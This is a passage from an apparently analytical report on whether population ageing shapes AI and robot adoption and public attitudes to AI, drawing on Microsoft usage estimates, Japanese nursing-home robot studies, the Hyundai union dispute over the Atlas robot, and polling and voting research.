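Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The estimates are based on anonymised data from Microsoft's software, adjusted for the use of other systems and for internet access. The table compares these shares with approximate old-age dependency ratios, based on UN population estimates.

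| Country | People aged 65+ per 100 aged 15–64 | AI users, first quarter of 2026 | AI users, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | under 5 | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 15–20 | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| United States | 25–30 | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 30–35 | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Spain | 30–35 | 44.2% | – |
| Denmark | 30–35 | 31.2% | – |
| France | 35–40 | 47.8% | 49.6% |
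| Germany | 35–40 | 31.1% | – |
| Italy | 40–45 | 30.2% | – |
| Japan | about 50 | 22.5% | 24.7% |

The second-quarter figures come from press accounts of Microsoft's next report. The figure for the Emirates is from the Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), and the one for France is from Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (2026). The others, and both figures for Japan, are from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

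Older countries in the table do not use more AI. The two youngest, the Emirates and Singapore, use the most, and the oldest, Japan, uses the least. But the Emirates and Singapore are also rich, and have many foreign workers, who keep their dependency ratios low. There is little pattern among the other countries. For example, France and Germany have similar age structures, but the rate of AI use is about 50% higher in France.

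The comparison cannot show whether ageing speeds the replacement of workers. It covers people rather than firms, so a student who uses a chatbot for homework counts the same as an accountant who uses one all day. A company system that handles customers' calls may add no users, even if it does the work of 50 people. Younger adults also tend to use chatbots more, so a country with many people in their fifties would have a lower rate of use even if its firms behaved like those elsewhere.

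Personal use of AI in a country can differ widely from use by its firms. France ranks fourth in the world on Microsoft's measure of personal use, and Denmark ranks 22nd. But Cette and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of French firms used three or more AI technologies in 2025, compared with more than 20% of Danish firms. According to Pulito and colleagues, 42% of Danish firms used some form of AI that year, the highest share in the EU.

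Microsoft's estimates are also less reliable for some countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Countries with too little data receive a regional average.

Ageing alone cannot explain the sudden recent rise in AI use in South Korea and Japan, because age structure hardly changes in a year. The share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, among the fastest increases anywhere. Mongolia, Laos and Cambodia, which have much younger populations, were also among the 15 fastest-growing countries. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages. On one standard test of knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with a model from 2023 to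 about 80% with one from 2024. A shortage of workers may still have made some employers quicker to use the better models.

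## Deployments in Japan and South Korea: care, services and factories

Japan's population is already very old and South Korea's is ageing even faster, so both countries are good places to study what has happened to particular jobs, which surveys of firms' AI use rarely show. Machines have so far mostly helped staff in Japanese nursing homes, but they have replaced staff in some South Korean cafés and shops. Much of what governments and companies have announced for other jobs is still a trial or a target.

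### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and will need about 570,000 more by 2040, for a total of 2.72 million, according to official estimates in a document from テクノエイド協会, a Japanese body that promotes assistive technology. Yet care work paid an average of only 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the minimum wage was 902 yen, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). The government sets the fees that nursing homes receive, which limits how much the homes can raise pay. A shortage can therefore last for years without the large pay rises that economic models predict.

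Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes in 2017, of which 26% used at least one robot. Japan's official definition of a robot is broad. It covers any machine that senses something, makes a decision and acts on it. The study groups the machines into three kinds:

- **Monitoring and communication robots.** Monitoring systems, in 15% of homes, are mostly sensors that alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed. Communication robots, in 3%, keep residents company.
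- **Transfer aids**, in 8% of homes, help staff lift residents, for example from a bed into a wheelchair. Staff wear some of these on their own bodies.
- **Mobility robots**, in 5% of homes, help residents to walk, bathe or use the toilet.

The homes that bought robots were slightly larger than the others and more likely to have a human resources manager. Because a simple comparison could therefore mislead, the study uses government subsidies as an instrumental variable. From 2015 the central government gave Japan's 47 prefectures money to improve care, and some spent part of it on robot subsidies, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. By 2017 prefectures planned to subsidise between zero and 1.16 robots per nursing home. Using these plans as the instrument, the study finds that adopting robots gave a home 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. It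 also made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff, a problem reported by about a third of all homes.

The whole increase was in staff on flexible contracts, which are often temporary or part-time and carry fewer benefits. The number of care workers on such contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The survey did not record hours, so some homes may have hired two part-time workers in place of one full-time worker. Robots may have made it easier to organise part-time work, which suits some carers, but homes can also let temporary staff go more easily.

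The subsidies seem a reasonable instrument. Prefectures with and without them had similar labour markets, and 43 of the 47 had introduced them by 2019, so those without them in 2017 were mostly just later to adopt them. Prefectures could spend the same money on recruitment, but the study adjusts for that.

The size of the effect is harder to believe, at about 12 extra care workers in an average home from equipment that often cost a few thousand dollars. Without the instrumental variable, homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes in areas where hiring is difficult are more likely to buy robots, so a simple comparison would understate the benefit. If so, that also suggests that shortages encourage adoption.

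Later surveys found an effect in the same direction, but much smaller. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) followed homes between 2020 and 2022. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, doubling the number of monitoring robots from the average of 7.7 per home was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Staff also left their jobs less often.

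Neither study shows where the extra staff came from. The robots eased the national shortage if these were people who could not otherwise have done the heavy lifting or would have left care work, but if they came from homes without robots, the shortage only moved to those homes.

Care homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used physical restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. But homes with mobility robots had more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to move about more. These are correlations, and well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots and also take better care of people.

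### Whether better machines would replace carers

The nursing-home robots augment carers, who keep their jobs, although there is some substitution within single tasks. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they now made fewer visits to residents' rooms. A person still has to go and help when a sensor detects a fall. Lee and colleagues found that staff spent more of their effort on the "human touch" side of care as robots took on more of the lifting and monitoring.

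A machine that could go and help by itself would be a much closer substitute for a carer. One candidate is AIREC, a Japanese humanoid robot that can help a person sit up or put on socks. BusinessWorld's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's aging population* reports that its developer, Sugano, does not expect it to be ready for nursing homes until around 2030, at an initial price of at least 10 million yen. Few humanoid robots touch people, because it is difficult to make them safe and to adapt their movements to each person.

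At 10 million yen, the robot would have to do nearly all of a carer's job to pay for itself. Spread over five years, that price comes to 2 million yen a year before maintenance and interest, while a full-time carer on the average 2017 wage earned about 1.9 million yen for 2,000 hours. But wages may rise, robots may get cheaper, and one robot could work several shifts.

Japanese law would allow nursing homes to make large cuts in staff. It requires at least one carer or nurse for every three residents. Long-stay homes had one for every 1.2 residents in 2017, so by a simple headcount they could have cut 60% of these staff and still met the minimum. They employ more than the law requires because the work needs them, but it could come to need fewer.

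Carers are less likely to be dismissed, at least at first, for two reasons. Long-stay homes are about 97% full and demand for places is high, so the country could use any time carers had to spare to look after more people. Hundreds of thousands of posts are also expected to be empty, so robots could substitute for human workers in a lot of care before any employed carer became unnecessary.

Studies reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues found care staff fairly receptive to robots for lifting and for indirect tasks, but more worried about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people. So the results from nursing homes are good evidence about sensors and lifting aids, but provide little evidence of how staff, residents or managers would treat a robot that could do the whole job.

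### Warehouses, shops, hospitals and security firms

A record number of Japanese logistics firms have gone bankrupt because they could not find enough staff, including 52 in 2025. Robots already carry goods, stack pallets and pick cases in some warehouses. They are not yet common across the industry, according to ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議's *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), a set of plans for individual industries from a committee of Japanese ministries. Warehouses often need several robots and software to connect them, and most firms handle too few goods to justify the cost. This fits the survey evidence that a firm's size affects adoption more than its need for workers does.

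Robot delivery to the customer's door is further off, because the robots have to cope with pedestrians, traffic, steps and customers who are not at home. The ministries hope robots will make some of these deliveries by 2030.

Small shops in South Korea have gone furthest in replacing staff. The country had about 9,000 unstaffed shops by the end of 2024, according to a National Fire Agency estimate quoted in the South China Morning Post. The payments company Samsung Card estimates that their number roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The shops sell coffee, ramen, flowers, pet supplies and clothes, usually around the clock.

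Many of these shops need little AI. Customers pick up the goods and pay at a machine, which a shop assistant used to do for them. Even Lounge X, the robot coffee company, still employs people to make the drinks in four other shops. Some of the unstaffed shops might never have opened if they had needed staff, in which case they replaced nobody.

There is less evidence from hospitals. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows a trial at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya in which a wheeled humanoid robot carried dishes on a tray. This is a support task, far removed from treating patients. The ministries' May 2026 plans did not yet include details for hospitals.

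Japanese security firms face a shortage of guards and an ageing workforce, and about 30 guards a year die at work, many while directing traffic. Some firms are starting to use robots for patrols. *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), a presentation by Japan's industry ministry, lists several reasons why these robots save less labour than expected. They have trouble with stairs and doors. Under one legal category for robots on public paths, a person has to control the machine remotely, so the firm still has to pay an operator. Customers also tend to order guards and robots under separate contracts, which makes it hard to plan one service around both.

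### Japan's target of 10 million robots

Japan aims to have about 10 million AI robots in use by 2040. The target is in *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), the national strategy that a committee of ministries (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) adopted in March and amended in May. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced the target to reporters on 30 June, according to The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

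The strategy is mainly about multi-purpose robots, which can move around, judge a situation and carry out different tasks. These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The strategy does not directly cover self-driving cars or drones. Nor does it focus on traditional factory arms that repeat one programmed weld, although the ministries do want more flexible robots to take over some welding and painting.

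The scale is very ambitious, at twice the number of industrial robots in all the world's factories in 2025. The ministries have published separate targets for some industries:

| Industry | Robots by 2030 | Robots by 2040 | Growth needed per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (small batches of varied products) | 160,000 | 2.21 million | 30% |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 35% |

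The 2030 figures are a small fraction of the total, so most of the robots would have to arrive in the 2030s. The ministries also say they calculated the targets assuming that all the necessary policy support will be available, so the targets are better read as goals than as forecasts.

The ministries themselves say that wheeled robots work well on flat factory floors but struggle outdoors, and that legged robots are not yet reliable even in simple surroundings. Robots that use AI to control their arms can do only simple tasks, and do them slowly and imprecisely. The plan until 2030 is therefore to use robots for patrolling and moving things, and to leave work that needs dexterity, such as assembling small parts, until later.

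According to the strategy, Japan's earlier robot plans, from 2015 and 2019, produced trials and individual successes but spread robots less widely than the government had hoped. There were too few specialist firms to install the machines, and demand was too low for makers to produce them in large numbers. This kept robots expensive, which in turn kept demand low.

The government now plans to break this circle by reducing the risk for large private buyers and by buying robots itself for uses such as construction, disaster response and defence. If that works, robots will spread sooner than wages alone would justify, as may already have happened in China.

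Officials link the target to the shortage of workers. Japan may have about 15 million fewer people of working age in 20 years, according to Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040*. Under the strategy, robots would at first supplement human labour, then increasingly both supplement and replace it over the longer term. The strategy's 18 fields include farming, hotels and elder care, as well as police work and defence, where replacing people has very different consequences.

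### AI as a workforce policy

*From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares official plans in South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang argue that the American debate is about workers losing jobs to AI, whereas these governments see a "labor allocation problem", with too few workers and many who have the wrong skills. The governments therefore treat AI as part of workforce policy, alongside training and targeted immigration.

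Japan mostly leaves companies to make the changes and offers them incentives to do so. South Korea gives its ministries a larger role, with regional training centres and retraining programmes. Taiwan explicitly gives ageing as the reason for its training policy.

These plans are evidence of how officials justify AI, but they do not show that workers agree or that the policies work. The plans also allow for AI replacing workers. South Korea's action plan for 2026 includes compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI, and China intends to build an early warning system for the effects of AI on employment. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang note that politicians have paid less attention to the replacement of manual and care workers than to that of office staff, even though shortages are greatest in manual and care work. This pattern is consistent with shortages making replacement less controversial,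 but the study did not test that explanation.

They also warn that jobs in some occupations could disappear within months, too fast for retraining to keep up. A robot that fills an empty post does not pay income tax, so even a successful policy could leave the state with less revenue to care for its older citizens.

South Korea also shows that an ageing country is not necessarily short of every kind of worker. It aims to have 500 factories run with AI by 2030. A paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says that AI may help with ageing in the long term, but that young people face a severe employment crisis today. Young people who can't find work are unlikely to see AI factories as the answer to a labour shortage.

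### The dispute at Hyundai

South Korea's car industry should be a good place to test whether labour shortages end opposition to machines. In January 2026, at a trade fair in Las Vegas, Hyundai Motor Group and its robotics company Boston Dynamics presented Atlas, a humanoid robot that Hyundai wants to use in its factories. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that by June the company's South Korean union was preparing to strike and intended to use the threat to win job protection against Atlas.

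Hyundai denied that robots were the issue. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, reported that the company said in July that the first Atlas robots would go only to a plant in the United States, in 2028, and that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions. Both accounts are probably partly true. Pay and bonuses took up much of the negotiation, but the union had included robots in it from early on.

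The strikes at Hyundai began in July and included the first full strike in ten years, on 21 August. Workers stopped for 60 hours, which halted production for 120 hours because the factories run two shifts. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, reports the company's lower figure of more than 1 trillion won. Either figure shows that Hyundai still depends heavily on the people who build its cars.

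The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, after 111 days, and the union scheduled a vote of its members for 31 August. Besides higher pay, the deal contains three terms that matter for automation:

- Both sides accept that robots and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, are essential to the company's competitiveness. They will share information about new technology and respond to it together, according to 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*.
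- Hyundai will hire 500 new production and technical workers, 200 of them in late 2027 and 300 in 2028.
- If the law on retirement changes, Hyundai will raise its retirement age without extending the pay cuts that older workers take before they retire, as 최 (2026), in *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*, reported.

*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the compromise between Hyundai Motor and its union as a trade in which the union accepts automation in return for job security. The union won a say in how robots are introduced, but nothing in the reported terms gives it the power to block them.

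Hyundai then opened a centre in the American state of Georgia in September to train Atlas for factory work, and a strike in South Korea can do little to stop that training. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that the company plans to use about 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide over the next few years. According to 권 (2026) in *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*, the group announced in November that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will test Atlas in its plants from 2027.

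The dispute shows that workers in an ageing country may still resist machines. It is weaker evidence of what happens when workers are scarce, because there is little sign that Hyundai struggles to fill jobs. The union had to bargain for the 500 new jobs, which an employer short of staff would have wanted to offer anyway. Its members also had good jobs to lose and wanted the option of retiring later, which would leave fewer vacancies for robots to fill.

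The situation is quite different in a nursing home with posts that nobody applies for, where staff may welcome a machine that spares them back strain. Opposition probably depends on whether the particular job is short of workers, and national age structure is a poor guide to that. The union could also lose leverage if robots could one day keep enough of the production lines running during a strike.

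### Who has been replaced and who has been helped

| Role | Sign of a shortage | In use now | Trial or plan | Effect on people so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers and nurses in nursing homes, Japan | Gap of 570,000 care workers by 2040 | Robots in 26% of homes in 2017, mostly sensors and lifting aids | AIREC humanoid, around 2030 | Helped. More staff, but hours unknown |
| Warehouse workers, Japan | 52 logistics firms bankrupt for lack of staff in 2025 | Robots that carry, stack and pick goods, at a limited number of sites | 1.6 million robots in logistics by 2040 | Some tasks replaced. Effect on jobs not measured |
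| Delivery workers, Japan | Same industry | Little so far | Some delivery tasks by 2030 | No clear effect yet |
| Security guards, Japan | Too few guards, and an ageing workforce | Early use of patrol robots | Entrance checks and car parks by 2030 | Mostly helped, because people still operate robots and respond to incidents |
| Hospital support staff, Japan | No specific figure | Little so far | Humanoid carrying dishes, on trial in Nagoya | No clear effect yet |
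| Café and shop staff, South Korea | Owners report trouble hiring, and rising wages | About 9,000 unstaffed shops by the end of 2024 | Further growth likely | Replaced, partly by customers serving themselves |
| Hyundai car workers, South Korea | Little sign of one | Conventional industrial robots | Atlas in a US plant from 2028 | Not replaced by Atlas. 500 new hires agreed |

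## Polls and votes: who welcomes AI and who resists it

Ageing could reduce opposition to AI in two ways, though there is little evidence for either. Retired people have no job for a machine to take, so an electorate with more of them might object less, but American polls from 2026 mostly contradict this. And if employers can't fill jobs, people of all ages might accept machines because nobody else will do the work. That idea is largely untested, and comparisons between countries give it little support.

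### Younger Americans fear for jobs, older ones want regulation

The table compares young and old adults in five American polls from 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the February figures for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the June figures. The March poll is Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov ran the first May poll with The Economist. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports the second, by Fox News.

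| Dates and sample | Answer | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Ever use AI chatbots | 66% | 23% |
| 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | AI's impact on society over 20 years will be negative | 48% | 35% |
| 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 81% (born 1997–2008) | 66% (born 1946–64) |
| 9–11 May, adults | AI development is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
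| 15–18 May, 1,002 registered voters | Very or extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation | 69% | 84% |
| 15–18 May, 1,002 registered voters | Regulation should put the public interest before innovation | 66% | 88% |
| 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 73% | 63% |
| 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 55% | 59% |

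Older Americans are less likely to expect AI to cut jobs, which fits the first idea. In YouGov's poll, adults under 30 were also more likely than older adults to worry that AI would replace jobs they and their families rely on, with 60% somewhat or very worried.

Even with no job at stake, older people are at least as concerned about AI as the young, and much keener on regulation. Few of the voters in the Fox News poll were under 30, so the gaps of 15 and 22 points are imprecise, but they are probably too wide to be due to chance.

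Older people are not more hopeful either. In the February survey, 15% of those over 65 expected AI to be good for society, compared with 14% of those under 30. The older group gave fewer negative answers largely because more of them were unsure (21%, compared with 8%).

Some polls show the opposite pattern or none. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. Voters chose between careful development, to manage risks to the country, and rapid development, to stay ahead of rivals like China. Eight in ten preferred caution, but voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to prefer speed. This does not directly contradict the May poll, because the mention of China may have influenced their answers and a voter can want both fast development and strict rules.

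Quinnipiac University found that overall concern about AI differed little between generations. Among the youngest, 78% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 82% of those born between 1946 and 1964 and 72% of those born earlier. YouGov found a 15-point age gap over whether AI is moving too fast, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% to 65% of every age group thought it was advancing too quickly.

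### Being old and being born early

A single poll cannot separate the effect of being old from that of being born early, because everyone over 65 today was born before 1962. If older people are wary of AI because they are retired or in poor health, wariness will grow as the population ages. But if they are wary because they first used computers late in life, the wariness will fade as people who used chatbots at 40 turn 70.

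Pew has asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life every year since 2021. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups grew from 12 points to 19, then shrank to 4. Ageing and generational replacement are too slow to explain this. Roughly seven-twelfths of people under 30 in 2026 were already adults in 2021. If 31% of them were still concerned, as in 2021, then 89% of those who had turned 18 since would have to be concerned to bring the whole group to 55%. It is much more likely that many young adults changed their minds. So did many people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell by 12 points in three years, while only about a fifth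 of the group's members were replaced.

Today's age differences are therefore a poor guide to opinion in 2040. People who are young now may stay worried about jobs as they get older, or stop worrying if the job losses don't happen.

Personal use of AI falls more steadily with age, and is higher among people with jobs. English, Posthofen and colleagues analysed the habits of more than 2,000 people in Britain in a YouGov research paper based mainly on polling from late 2025. With other characteristics held constant, each extra year of age lowered the chance of using AI weekly by about half a percentage point, and having a regular job raised it by 11 points. A retired person of 70 would therefore be about 26 points less likely to use AI weekly than an otherwise similar worker of 40, with about 15 of those points due to age and 11 to not working.

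The part that comes from not working should persist in future generations of retired people, but some of the rest may not. The share of Americans over 65 who use chatbots rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of its question, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

### An American poll with Japan's age structure

Even if age groups kept their current opinions, an older electorate would differ little from today's. The overall result of a poll is the average of the age groups' answers, weighted by their size:

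$$\bar{c} = \sum_a w_a\,c_a$$

Here c is the share of age group a who give an answer, and w is the group's share of all adults. On UN population estimates, Americans aged 18–29, 30–49, 50–64 and 65 or over make up roughly 20%, 33%, 23% and 24% of adults. In Japan the shares are about 14%, 28%, 24% and 34%. With Japan's weights, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited would be

$$0.14(55) + 0.28(51) + 0.24(47) + 0.34(59) \approx 53.3$$

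With American weights, the same calculation gives 52.8, so a ten-point increase in the share of people over 65 raises concern by half a point. The next table shows the same calculation for other Pew questions.

| Answer | American age structure | Japanese age structure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 52.8% | 53.3% | +0.5 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 70.7% | 69.6% | −1.1 |
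| AI's impact on society will be negative | 39.6% | 38.7% | −0.9 |
| Ever use AI chatbots | 48.5% | 44.2% | −4.3 |

Only chatbot use changes by more than about a point. Older people vote more than young people in many countries, which would enlarge the changes. But even if nobody under 65 could vote, 59% of the electorate would be more concerned than excited about AI, about 6 points above the current figure. By comparison, concern among all American adults rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, from 37% to 52%.

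Age structure does not explain much of the difference between countries either. In 2025, 50% of American adults and 28% of Japanese adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Giving Japan the American age structure would lower its figure to about 26% and slightly widen the gap.

The calculation assumes that people of a given age would have the same opinions in any society. This is wrong if a shortage of workers changes the opinions of both young and old, as it would under the second idea.

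### Opinion in older and younger countries

If labour scarcity makes societies more accepting of AI, concern should be lower in countries with older populations. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of adults in 25 countries, conducted in the first half of 2025. For ten of those countries, the table compares the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI with the approximate old-age dependency ratio, based on UN estimates.

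| Country | People aged 65+ per 100 aged 15–64 | More concerned than excited | Aged 50 and over | Aged 18–34 | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 50 | 28% | 38% | 14% | 41% |
| Italy | 40–45 | 50% | 58% | 34% | 37% |
| Greece | 35–40 | 47% | 59% | 18% | 22% |
| Germany | 35–40 | 29% | 35% | 20% | 70% |
| France | 35–40 | 35% | 42% | 25% | 47% |
| Spain | 30–35 | 39% | 45% | 24% | 55% |
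| South Korea | 30–35 | 16% | no significant gap | no significant gap | 55% |
| United States | 25–30 | 50% | 54% | 47% | 44% |
| Brazil | 15–20 | 48% | 60% | 32% | 36% |
| India | 10–15 | 19% | no significant gap | no significant gap | 89% |

A country's dependency ratio is almost unrelated to its level of concern about AI (the correlation is about 0.1). Japan, Germany and South Korea are old or ageing fast and relatively unworried, but Italy and Greece are also old and among the most worried. India is young and among the least worried.

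The dependency ratio is only a rough measure of labour scarcity. Greece and Spain, for example, have had much higher unemployment than Japan or Germany, which would fit the idea that scarcity matters. The United States does not fit, because unemployment there was low in 2025 and concern about AI was as high as in Italy.

Low concern about AI does not necessarily mean that people welcome it. Only 16% of Japanese and 22% of South Korean adults were more excited than concerned, while 55% and 61% were equally excited and concerned. This could be partly because survey respondents in East Asia often choose the middle option.

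The age pattern within countries is clearer outside the United States. In 18 of the 25 countries polled, adults over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. In Japan, the oldest country, the gap was 24 points. This is strong evidence against the idea that older people accept AI because they have no job to lose, although most of the polling predates the recent jump in concern among young Americans.

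Trust in government seems to matter more than age structure. Across all 25 countries, concern about AI has a correlation of about −0.5 with trust in one's own country to regulate it. Poushter and colleagues found a similar link between individuals in 19 countries, where people who were excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Either attitude could cause the other. If trust reduces concern, a trusted government could introduce AI with less opposition even without a labour shortage.

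A newer Pew survey of 37 countries also found that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries, which tend to be older (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People in these countries were also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Americans were the third most pessimistic about jobs (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*).

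Gallup's results seem more optimistic. In 34 of the 37 countries it polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell 2026) also notes high levels of worry in Western countries. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can enjoy using AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

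The type of work at risk may explain why rich, ageing countries are not more accepting of AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs as especially acute in advanced economies. Labour shortages in these economies, however, are often worst in care and manual work. A family may be unable to find a carer for a grandparent while a graduate daughter can't find her first office job, but a national poll records only their overall feeling about AI.

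### Testing the effect of a shortage directly

None of these polls mentions unfilled posts, so they cannot show whether people would accept a machine because no worker was available. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same machine to everyone, such as a robot that helps nursing-home residents out of bed. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would read that a carer's post had been empty for a year, and the other half would read that the home would dismiss a carer. Any difference in approval beyond chance would come from the shortage.

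The experiment should repeat the comparison for roles such as police officers and benefits officials, because the argument about disempowerment depends on those roles. Each version would need about 1,600 people to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points, which is more than the total sample of most national polls. The result would still only show what people say about an imagined case.

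### Care, policing and government

Polls show that many people view AI favourably in policing as well as in health care and transport. English and colleagues asked people in several Western countries whether AI had so far had a positive or negative effect in different areas. Between 46% (United States) and 61% (Germany) saw a positive effect on health care, and opinions on transport were also largely favourable. Many people, including 55% of Germans, also saw a positive effect on fighting crime.

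In every country polled except Denmark and Spain, more people thought AI had made the running of local and national government worse than thought it had improved it. The gap was 27 points in the United States and 20 in Britain and France. Denmark leaned positive by 7 points, and Spain was evenly split. Even fewer people thought AI had been good for democracy, from 6% in Britain to 16% in Canada. When answering about democracy, people may have been thinking more about fake videos and political advertising than about officials losing their jobs to software.

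These questions are about AI's effects so far, and people can approve of software that finds stolen cars without wanting fewer police officers. Most people still seem to want a human involved. Quinnipiac University asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a person at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted both the tool and a person. And 80% would refuse a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

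Older Americans are more accepting of AI in the armed forces, which matters for the fourth step of the argument. In the same poll, Americans born between 1997 and 2008 opposed using AI to select military targets by 69% to 24%, while those born between 1928 and 1945 supported it by 47% to 32%. The youngest generation also opposed using AI for military surveillance, by 58% to 36%, while those born between 1946 and 1964 supported it by 53% to 36%.

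Older Americans want stricter AI regulation in general but are less opposed to military uses than the young. Having no job to lose probably doesn't explain this difference, since few people of any age have jobs selecting military targets. Older Americans may trust the armed forces more, or think less about the technology's mistakes. If that trust comes from when they grew up, the next generation of retired people will not inherit it. The oldest group in the poll was also small, so its exact figures are unreliable. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that older voters will be the most cautious about every use of AI.

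Support for regulation is widespread, at least in principle. English and colleagues found that a majority in every country they surveyed preferred effective rules to letting AI develop freely, even if the rules slowed it down.

### Robots and support for radical parties

The opinions people give in polls may never affect how they vote. Studies of industrial robots cover an earlier technology, but they show how people voted. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

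A voter's current job is a misleading guide to how much robots have affected them. A man who would once have been a welder may now drive a delivery van because robots do the welding, and driving a van looks safe from robots. Anelli and his colleagues therefore estimated which job each person would probably have had before automation, and combined this with how easily robots could do that job and how fast the country was adopting them. In simplified form,

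$$\text{exposure}_i = \left(\sum_o p_{io}\,\theta_o\right) \times r$$

Here p is the probability, based on earlier employment patterns, that person i would have worked in occupation o; θ is how easy that occupation is to automate; and r is the pace of robot adoption in the country at the time.

People with more exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after adjusting for other common explanations such as hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalisation. They also showed more signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction. In the United States, *Political Machinery* (Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, 2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in local labour markets more exposed to robots.

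Many radical parties, however, campaign mainly against immigration or trade, and a government they join may do nothing to slow automation. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) used three survey experiments to test whether telling American workers about automation's effects on jobs would change their policy views. The workers became more convinced that automation was a threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Discontent caused by automation can therefore weaken trust in democracy without leading to any limits on automation.

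If so, opposition to automation is a weaker check on power than it looks, even where workers are plentiful, and could help a leader who wants to remove other checks. This is an inference, because the studies measured votes and attitudes, not what the parties did in office.

### Replacing people who retire

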